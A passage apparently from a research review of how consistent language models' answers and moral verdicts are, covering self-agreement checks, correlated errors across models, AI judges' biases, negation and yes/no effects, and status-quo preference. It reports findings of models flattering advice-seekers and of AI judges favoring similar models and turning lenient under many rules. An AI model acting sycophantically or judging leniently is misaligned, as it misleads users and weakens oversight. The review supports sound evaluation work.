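No consistent error on FinQA seems to have counted as identical, perhaps because the same number can be written in several ways. Nearly all of the 1,213 errors had a perfect consistency score, so the real share of repeated mistakes is probably higher than 77.7%. The formula also allows no score between 0.6 and 1 on multiple-choice questions. This explains why raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 removed hardly any consistent errors, which Zhang and colleagues offer as a sign that the problem is structural.

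Negation needs separate treatment because it changes the right answer. A model that gives the same answer to a question and its negation has made a mistake, although it looks stable. Zhang and colleagues say only that they compared answers in a "canonical frame", which might mean that they adjusted for the reversal and counted a proper change of answer as agreement. But they also suggest that the consistent errors on negated questions may occur because models miss the reversal, which would make more sense if repeated answers counted as consistent.

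The results are inconclusive. Consistent errors made up 6.26% of GPT 5.5's observations on negation and 0.24% of Claude's, although the two models had fairly similar rates on most other variations. If the score counted repeated answers as consistent, Claude's low rate could mean only that it responded to the word "not".

This affects the main table, because correct answers to negated questions would then be counted as "inconsistent but right", a cell with only 1,577 entries. The published rates imply at least 1,000 observations on negation. If most of them are in that cell, more than half of the other flagged answers were wrong, and a failure is much stronger evidence of error than it appears from the table. The value of a pass would hardly change, since only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors involve negation.

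### Asking the same question fifty times

Many AI systems measure confidence more simply, by how often a model gives the same answer to an identical question. Ding (2026) audited this signal in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had collected the answers, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

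The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the rank correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59. Ding's published rates for GPQA also show how well a pass predicted a correct answer, if a pass means at least 80% of the answers agreed.

| Model | Questions passed | Wrong overall | Wrong after a pass | Wrong after a failure | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
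|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% | 68% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 42% | 28% | 62% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% | 65% | 1.2 |

The largest model passed the consistency check most often, but a pass was the weakest evidence that its answer was correct. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Anthropic's models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 88% of the questions consistently, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20% of its consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes on GPQA, so the ratios are more informative than the error rates.

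Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Repeating the questions any number of times with the options in a fixed order would not have exposed this.

AI judges can have the same fault. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on choosing the better of two replies. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the reply in its favored position about 69% of the time, even though every reply appeared in both positions. On a benchmark with known correct verdicts, its agreement with them was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Claude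 Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem. The other 14 judges tested for both reliability and position bias didn't combine the two so clearly, so reliable judges aren't usually badly biased. Swapping the positions of the replies can identify the ones that are, which repeating the same comparison can't do.

There is still a good case for using agreement. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested whether right answers resemble a model's other answers to the same question more than wrong ones do. They found widespread support for this tendency across eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries. Confidence scores based on it could also outperform the closest alternatives. This is compatible with Ding's results because the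 tendency holds on average, and a right answer will resemble the others less when most of a model's answers to a question share a mistake.

### Better models, stubborn errors

Making models larger seems to remove inconsistent errors faster than consistent ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and asked each question 15 more times. They called an error consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the first. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

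Suppose a model makes 100 consistent and 200 inconsistent errors per 1,000 questions, and its successor makes 100 consistent and 50 inconsistent errors. The successor is wrong half as often, but the share of wrong answers that pass a consistency check has risen from one-third to two-thirds. The likelihood ratio of a pass has therefore fallen from at most 3 to at most 1.5. If this trend continues, consistency checks will add less and less to what an examiner already knows from a good model's overall accuracy.

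Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting the errors, scoring each by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies scored 0.88 on the inconsistent errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, and 0.46 on its consistent errors. The drop is partly due to how they selected the consistent errors, which by definition show no variation. A classifier that read the model's internal states did not depend on that variation, but its score still fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

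### Mistakes that different models share

A second model might reveal consistent errors that a model's own answers can't, and Tan and colleagues found some support for this. When a Qwen model made a consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's internal states to the classifier also improved detection for every model they tested.

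Other studies found much more overlap. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 erred independently, both would be wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 observations they had in common. The models shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many. This comparison probably understates the excess. The expected total seems to include errors of every kind, because two models that are each wrong about 10% of the time would both be wrong on about 45 observations by chance. If so, it should be compared with the 282 observations on which both models were wrong, which is 6.3 times the expected number.

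An excess of this sort can arise without a shared bias, because some questions are harder than others for all models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong option. For 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

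Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, they have 9 of the 18 possible percentage points of extra agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with ability across 130 models, even between models from different developers. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after allowing for how accurate those models were. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version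 of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Across these problems, the share of models that chose the most common wrong answer ranged from 23%, about what chance would produce, to 100%.

Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because weak models also lower a vote's accuracy. Without an answer key, nobody would know which model was best, so a vote might still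 be sensible.

### Right on average, wrong somewhere

Most of these studies have examined answers that stay the same when they should change. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) started from answers that change when they shouldn't. They wrote dozens of questions about each of several hundred cases in law, finance and medicine, and varied which answer the question suggested. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which of its offices to file the claim against. The model has to answer both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other versions name a wrong category or mention a fact that suggests one.

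The nine open models in the study answered 52% to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but none got every version right for even one case. On multiple-choice questions, they were right 48% to 60% of the time and got every version right in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases. Framing affected their multiple-choice scores, which were 55% to 62% with neutral wording and 70% to 90% when the question named the right option.

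The zero for yes-or-no questions is less surprising given that each case had about 63 of them on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each one correctly would get every question right in only about 4% of cases. The average scores were also close to 50%, which a model with no understanding could get by always answering "yes", because every question had a plain and a negated form with opposite answers.

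Some of the failures are also open to dispute. People often use "no" loosely in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" Another version asks whether the case is a courts question "based on" the customer's annoyance at the closure. The key answer is "no" because the reason is bad, even though the category is right. A model that said "yes" may have misread the question without changing its view of the case.

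The multiple-choice results are better evidence of how errors are distributed. If errors had been independent, Microsoft's Phi-4 would have answered every version correctly in about 0.00002% of cases. It did so in more than a third. Its answers to different versions of a case were far from independent, since it got some cases right in every version and repeatedly got others wrong.

### Applying these rates to questions with no key

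If an examiner applied the likelihood ratio of 1.5 to a question with no answer key, a pass would raise the estimated chance that a verdict is right from, say, 50% to 60%. With the highest possible ratios for FinQA and CFA Level 1, it would rise to 55% and 68% respectively. Both sets come from finance, and the same two models answered both, so the gap between finance and ethics may well be larger.

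Mistakes in answer keys are one reason consistent errors can look more common than they are. When the key is wrong, a good model will repeatedly give the right answer and be marked wrong. Ding found GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabeled, including one that GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got wrong according to the key.

Other features work in the opposite direction, and they are probably more important. Developers can find and train away mistakes on questions with answer keys, but not mistakes that nobody can identify. A confused model can switch among the several wrong answers that a multiple-choice exam usually offers, whereas a verdict of "at fault" or "not at fault" has only one wrong answer. And if models from different companies learned the same moral mistake from the same human writing, neither rewording the question nor asking a second company's model would reveal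 it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a consistency filter on a small sample with known answers before using it in a new field, to measure how many errors get through. This test isn't possible for uncheckable questions, because no such sample exists.

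## Measured inconsistencies in the moral judgments of language models

For moral dilemmas, researchers can only count how often verdicts change when they should stay the same.

### A preference for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing language models with people. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered the same 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people.

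Psychologists call this omission bias. Someone may sincerely believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so the bias isn't an inconsistency in itself. The same belief might explain part of a result on the group questions, reported in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

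In the second study, most of the models leaned toward answering "no" however a dilemma was worded, which is harder to excuse than the first study's effect. The 474 human participants didn't show this tendency. Cheung and colleagues wrote equivalent versions of each dilemma, so that the same choice was a "yes" in one and a "no" in another. In 404 Media's illustration, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question is either "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Someone who answers "no" to both stays in the first case and leaves in the second.

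Asking both versions separates the two biases. Suppose a model answers "yes" to leaving 20% of the time and "no" to staying 50% of the time. On average, it recommends leaving 35% of the time, which measures its preference for inaction. The 30-point gap between the versions measures its preference for the word "no".

The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, the gap between versions averaged 4.6 points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. At the largest gap, the advice changed in at least 33.7% of cases, so by the f/2 bound at least 17% of the answers were wrong. This assumes the versions were equivalent, which they may not have been. 404 Media says the questions asked whether the writer would be in the wrong for doing something, and then for not doing it. Someone who thought both choices acceptable could consistently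 answer "no" twice. But people hardly leaned toward "no" on the same questions, so this would explain the gap only if the models were much more permissive than people.

Chatbot training probably introduced both biases. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text or in Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that developers can't detect such biases just by asking people how good a chatbot's replies are. This makes sense because someone who rates a single reply doesn't see that the opposite wording would have produced the opposite advice. But the study compared models from only one family, and *Large language models amplify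 human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, concludes only that fine-tuning is the likely source. It is also debatable whether a lean toward "no" is a moral mistake at all.

### Disagreeing with a statement and its negation

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested how negation affects the answers of 16 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their 14 dilemmas concerns a repairman who can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. He has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model must agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Two longer versions add the goal, for example that he should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. They gave each model every version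 of every dilemma 30 times, for 26,880 responses in all.

Agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" both count as support for the action. The Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest rate of support across the versions minus the lowest. If a model supports the robbery 20% of the time in one version and 70% in another, its index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the wording makes no difference.

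The four small open models scored between 0.64 and 0.86. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.37. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest scores, at 0.18, which was still more than random variation would produce. Setting the temperature to zero didn't lower the scores of the models Elkins and Chun tried it on. Financial dilemmas had an average index of 0.65 and medical ones 0.36, but there were only two dilemmas in each field, so the difference could easily be a coincidence.

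The index overstates the effect of negation, because the longer versions change more than the word "not". The two short versions are a cleaner test. A model that must either agree or disagree should agree with one statement as often as it disagrees with the other, so its two rates of agreement should add up to 100%, like the forecasts for an event and its negation.

| Models | Agree that the person should act | Agree that the person should not act | Total |
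|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models disagreed with both statements about three-quarters of the time, which looks like the same lean toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The US models averaged close to 100% but failed badly in some cases. On the robbery, they agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he shouldn't.

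The second figure more plausibly reflects a misunderstanding of the form than the models' moral views. Taken literally, it means that leading commercial models almost always rejected the statement that a man should not commit robbery. But the instructions never defined what "agree" referred to, and the models had to choose before giving their reasons. A model may have answered "disagree" to mean that it disagreed with robbing the store.

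The human coding supports this explanation. Two annotators read 198 responses, including 102 that the automatic scoring had counted as support for the action. They found that 39 of the 102 didn't support it, and that the model opposed it in 25 of those 39. When Elkins and Chun used the human codes to estimate genuine support, they got 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". This gap is much smaller than the scores of the small models suggest, although 198 responses are too few for a precise estimate. A model could consistently disagree with both statements if it thought the action permissible but not required, but the annotators found only one response that took that position.

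Even if the models misunderstood the form, some of their responses contradict themselves. In 13% of the responses that the annotators read, the reasons opposed the stated decision. The rate was 32% for the small open models and below 5% for both commercial groups.

### The same quarrel told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this problem by letting models assign blame directly. For each of the 2,939 Reddit quarrels in their dataset, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or there is too little information. The models then judged 11 altered versions of each quarrel, which produced 129,156 judgments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each judgment with the same model's majority verdict from three runs on the original post.

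| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Verdict changed by trivial edits | Verdict changed by retelling | Minimum error rate if retellings are equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 8.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 15.1% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 12.1% |

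The last column applies the f/2 bound to the retellings. Some of the changes it counts are mild, such as from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault". Across all kinds of alteration, 58% of the changes reversed whether the narrator was to blame, the question that matters most to the person asking. If that share also holds for retellings, about 14% of retellings reversed the answer to that question, and at least 7% of the answers to it were wrong.

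Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the trivial edits as noise, because 7.5% lies within the range of the first column. But the two figures measure different things. The first counts any disagreement among three runs, while the second compares one new answer with a majority. Suppose a model gives its less common verdict with probability p, and only two verdicts are in play:

- Three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p).
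- A fourth run differs from the majority of those three with probability p(1 − p) × (1 + 4p(1 − p)).

The second probability is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first. For GPT-4.1, a fourth run on the unedited post should therefore differ only about 1% to 3% of the time. The trivial edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts, so changing the weather or the time of day in a post probably affects some of them. The 8.2% of verdicts that changed for DeepSeek could be noise.

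It's also unclear how much of the larger effect comes from the change of narrator. One of the two retellings keeps the first person but drops the forum's jargon and ends by asking "Am I at fault?" It changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so most of the effect appears even when the narrator stays the same. The models may be responding to signs that a post comes from this forum, where commenters find most posters not at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also concede that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act seems, which could be a good reason to judge it differently.

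Another six alterations add a hint about who is to blame. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, this sentence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, so the models didn't simply agree with the user. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised it by 4.3 points. These are weak checks of consistency at best, since other people's opinions are some evidence about who is to blame.

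Verdicts also depend on how the examiner asks for them. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Across the original format and these two variations, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that only 35.7% of cases kept their verdict across three ways of asking. That figure seems to include a test in which the models received a post with no instructions and wrote free-form advice, which another model then sorted into five verdicts. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Some of the changes in verdict must come from the sorting, because two people who sorted a sample of replies agreed on only 66% of them.

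The 100 posts were also unusually hard, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers for each of the four substantive verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts rarely change. The effect of how the question was asked is therefore hard to compare with the 24.3% for retellings.

### Ambiguous cases change most

Verdicts that blame everyone or nobody are much less stable than verdicts that blame one side. By one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's counts, "nobody is at fault" changed 54% of the time and "the other party is at fault" only 8.9%. (They also give 30.2% for the first figure, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.)

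To measure ambiguity directly, they put 200 of the posts to each model 15 times and calculated the normalized entropy of its verdicts:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) ÷ ln 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of answers that gave each of the five verdicts. The result is 0 if all answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the verdicts. Ten answers with one verdict and five with another give about 0.40.

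The models were more likely to change their verdicts on posts with higher entropy. The estimated chance that an alteration would change the verdict was 15% to 25%, depending on the model, at an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.40. An examiner can therefore find many of the fragile cases just by repeating the question.

This method misses many other inconsistencies. The correlation between entropy and changed verdicts was 0.49 for DeepSeek but only 0.23 for GPT-4.1, which almost always gives the same verdict when asked again. For about 38% of the quarrels, the verdict stayed the same through every trivial edit but changed when the quarrel was retold.

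Models that reason at length before answering also had trouble with the ambiguous cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed depending on how the question was asked. When one model stopped to re-check its conclusion on a post, the others did so on the same post 85% of the time. Verdicts stayed the same 38% of the time on posts where the models re-checked under all three ways of asking, compared with 76% on posts where they never re-checked. Hard cases probably caused both the re-checking and the instability.

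### Siding with whoever tells the story

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, the best-known measure of how much models flatter people who ask for advice. It detects replies that protect the user's self-image, for example by offering sympathy without criticism or accepting a doubtful premise. Eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to requests for advice, compared with 60% for people.

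One part of ELEPHANT uses 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum in which the top comment found the writer at fault. The models cleared the writer in 42% of these posts on average, with a range of 18% to 65%. In one post, the writer couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of trash on a branch. The top comment blamed the writer because visitors are expected to take their trash home from parks without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

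This part of ELEPHANT treats the forum's opinion as an answer key, so it isn't a consistency check. It also can't distinguish a model that favors the writer from one that is lenient with everybody. Telling the same quarrel from the other side helps to distinguish them. In work that van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite, Cheng and colleagues presented quarrels from opposing perspectives, and the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. This agrees with Klem and Peters's results and is open to the same objection, that nobody may have been at fault.

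Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested models on stories retold in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. The models less often blamed only the original narrator or only the other party, and more often blamed everyone or nobody. A model that simply sided with the user should have blamed the original narrator more often in these retellings. Flattery may explain some of the changed verdicts, but it can't explain this pattern on its own.

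Training seems to encourage the flattery. Cheng and colleagues scored preferred and rejected replies from the datasets developers use to train chatbots, and found that the preferred replies were more flattering. This fits the Llama comparison, where the biases appeared only in the version tuned as a chatbot.

### Existing policies and new ones

A political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already the policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

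ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo that is close to an automated version of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas, set the size of the trade-off in each at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and described the policy in every version once as new and once as existing. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 responses. The chatbots advised going ahead with about 34% of the new policies and keeping about 70% of the existing ones.

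The researchers estimated that the odds of a favorable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The two averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66). The larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same dilemma.

If the two versions were equivalent and every reply gave a clear verdict, the advice must have changed in at least 36% of pairs, and at least 18% of the answers were wrong. But the versions aren't strictly equivalent, because repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own and a government's decision to adopt it is weak evidence in its favor. These differences seem too small to double the rate of approval, especially at every size of trade-off, but they make this a soft check.

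The bias may also be narrower than it appears from the headline figures. The researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but that could be good advice for a person who already owns a charger.

### One rule at a time

Moral principles constrain each other logically, as probabilities do. If an action breaks one rule in a code, it breaks the code. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested whether judge models follow this logic (*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, 2026). They used 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules include some about style, such as being concise, and some about safety, such as not encouraging self-harm.

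Six models acted as judges of 500 conversations between a user and an AI system. Each judge first assessed a conversation against one rule at a time, in separate calls, and then against the whole set. It could answer that the conversation broke the rules (scored 1), that it didn't (0), or that it was unsure (½). The judge is consistent if:

score for the whole set = highest score for any single rule

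In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI system replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that the reply broke that rule, but when it was given all 57 rules, it found no violations.

The judges contradicted themselves on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and on 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Chance could account for some of the increase, because small error rates add up across many rules, as they do across the careful author's many claims. A judge that wrongly flagged each rule 1% of the time would raise at least one false alarm on 2% of conversations with two rules, but on 44% with 57 rules (1 − 0.99⁵⁷).

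With the full set, though, each judge's verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed by more than chance would explain, nearly always toward leniency. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, but all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a safety rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the model.

When Liao and colleagues had the judge models list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict nearly always matched the list, so the models could apply the logic. The contradictions appeared between separate calls, as they seem to with forecasting models.

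There is sometimes a good case for the lenient verdict. In an example on Liao and colleagues' project page, a slightly drunk user asks whether to take the wheel from a much drunker driver, and the AI system's answer is yes. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged this a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illegal behavior. Given all the rules, it reached the lenient verdict on the grounds that the advice encouraged safety. Lawyers also read each provision of a statute in light of the others, but they can usually rely on an order of priority written by legislators, while the AI judges applied one that nobody had specified.

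### Newer models

Newer models still show these effects. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, contradicted itself in Liao and colleagues' test, as did the other five judges. It is one of the company's smaller models, so the strongest ones may do better. ScholarPeer reports that two newer models from 2026 also preferred existing policies to new ones.

Elkins and Chun's scores don't show steady progress either. GPT-5.2 had an index of 0.37, twice that of its predecessor, GPT-5.1, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it may not be worse. Reasoning before answering seems to help more. Grok 4.1's index was 0.20 with reasoning, compared with 0.47 without it.

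The largest yes–no biases and the 24.3% figure for retellings come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and may be out of date. The studies of later models used different checks, so their results can't show whether either effect has shrunk.

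## Whether a changed verdict shows a moral mistake

A changed verdict proves a mistake only if both versions of the case should get the same answer. Every minimum error rate derived from a flip rate depends on that premise, and critics can dispute it while accepting all the measurements.

If the premise fails for only some pairs, the minimum error rate falls but usually stays above zero. If a share q of the changed verdicts are legitimate, the minimum drops from f/2 to f(1 − q)/2. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a quarrel changed 24.3% of verdicts. If a third of those changes were legitimate, the models were still wrong at least 8% of the time. More than nine-tenths of the changes would have to be legitimate to bring the minimum below 1%.

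### When the test measures the answer format

A model that answers "no" to a moral question may be rejecting the action, but it may also just favor the word "no" or whichever option comes last. If the question is "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", all three explanations predict the same reply. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) separates them using 20 dilemmas, 19 of which were taken word for word from the materials Cheung and colleagues had used to find the bias toward "no".

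Huang's design flips each irrelevant feature in balanced pairs and combines the flips:

- The verb changes from "approve" to "oppose", so that "no" now supports the action.
- The printed order changes from "yes or no" to "no or yes".
- Arbitrary labels replace "yes" and "no", and then trade meanings.

Flipping the verb in the question helps distinguish the model's opinion from a bias toward a particular answer. Flipping the order of the answers shows whether that bias is toward the word or its position. Using arbitrary labels for the answers shows whether the model tends to affirm or deny whatever the question proposes, regardless of the word used to express it.

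Huang scores the bias from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean a pull toward "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without extended reasoning, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. If "no" comes first, position pulls toward "yes" instead, and the total should shrink to −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, the leading models showed almost no tendency to affirm or deny once arbitrary labels replaced the words. Huang concluded that the bias came from order and wording, not moral judgment. The November revision, which covers ten models and 1.35 million trials, complicates that conclusion. The largest biases still come from wording and order, but several newer models tend to affirm whatever the question proposes, leaning toward approving when asked whether they approve and toward opposing when asked whether they oppose. This tendency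 is hard to dismiss as an accident of how the question is printed. It reached +0.42 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although a simple comparison of "approve" and "oppose" questions showed a bias of only −0.08 because other biases nearly canceled it.

Still, good evidence suggests that the models have a steadier underlying judgment. Huang had models rate each action, and separately its alternative, on scales of 0–10 and 0–100 that ran in either direction. After conversion to a scale from −1 to 1, the leading models' ratings of a dilemma typically varied by only 0.12 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, compared with 0.40 for a small Qwen model. Models also wrote in their own words what they would do. They took a clear side in 97.5% of these 23,035 replies, and their choices agreed closely with their ratings (median correlation 0.87).

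*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows how an answer format can create the appearance of moral values. Oh and Demberg revisited a study in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model had to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", which spared different people. Llama 2 seemed to favor the old over the young. When Oh and Demberg relabeled the cases "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's valid answers were "(B)", and its apparent values almost entirely reversed.

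The original scenarios were unbalanced. In about three-quarters of the comparisons involving age, the first case spared the old. A model that always chose the first case would therefore appear to favor the old, even if age had no effect on its choices.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 formats, varying details such as labels, order and punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of scenarios, and three smaller models did so for 1.3% or less. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are probably out of date.

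A verdict that changes because of the answer format is weaker evidence of a moral mistake. If a model's ratings and free replies agree while its yes-or-no answers vary, it probably has a fairly stable view that the yes-or-no format distorts. Someone studying what the model values should then trust its ratings more than its yes-or-no answers.

But a user who asks a yes-or-no question still gets an answer that depends on how the question was formatted. Developers who use models to approve or reject content also rely only on the one-word answer. For these uses, Huang's result mostly moves the fault from the model's judgment to the step that turns that judgment into an answer.

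Huang also kept the text of each dilemma fixed, so the stable ratings can't show how a model would respond if the dilemma were retold. And stable ratings may be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash ranked several dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others in the opposite order from the other leading models, and its free choices matched its ratings. If there is a correct ranking, either Gemini or the other models are consistently wrong about these dilemmas.

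### When the wording carries information

Rewording a case can also change the evidence a judge has about it. Someone who reads "I lost my temper, but she started it" has only one party's word for who started it. A third-person story may present the same claim as established fact. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of the claim in the first version and 100% sure in the second, and blames the woman only if the claim is at least 80% likely to be true. The judge then blames her only in the second version, and both verdicts are reasonable.

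Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think that models weigh a narrator's credibility, which would explain why some protests of innocence backfired. Some of the edits also changed the facts. One replaced the line "I felt bad for blowing up" with a sentence saying that the response was justified. A fair judge might well be harder on someone who shows no remorse.

Two other examples have similar problems. One third-person retelling changed "my ex" to "their partner" in a story about an old gaming chair the ex had given the narrator. Another edit, which counted as surface noise, deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. Two reviewers judged that 94 of 100 edited posts passed every check, so most edits are probably cleaner than these. But all three examples come from posts on which at least three of the four models changed their verdict, and faulty edits may be more common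 where verdicts changed than among the edits overall.

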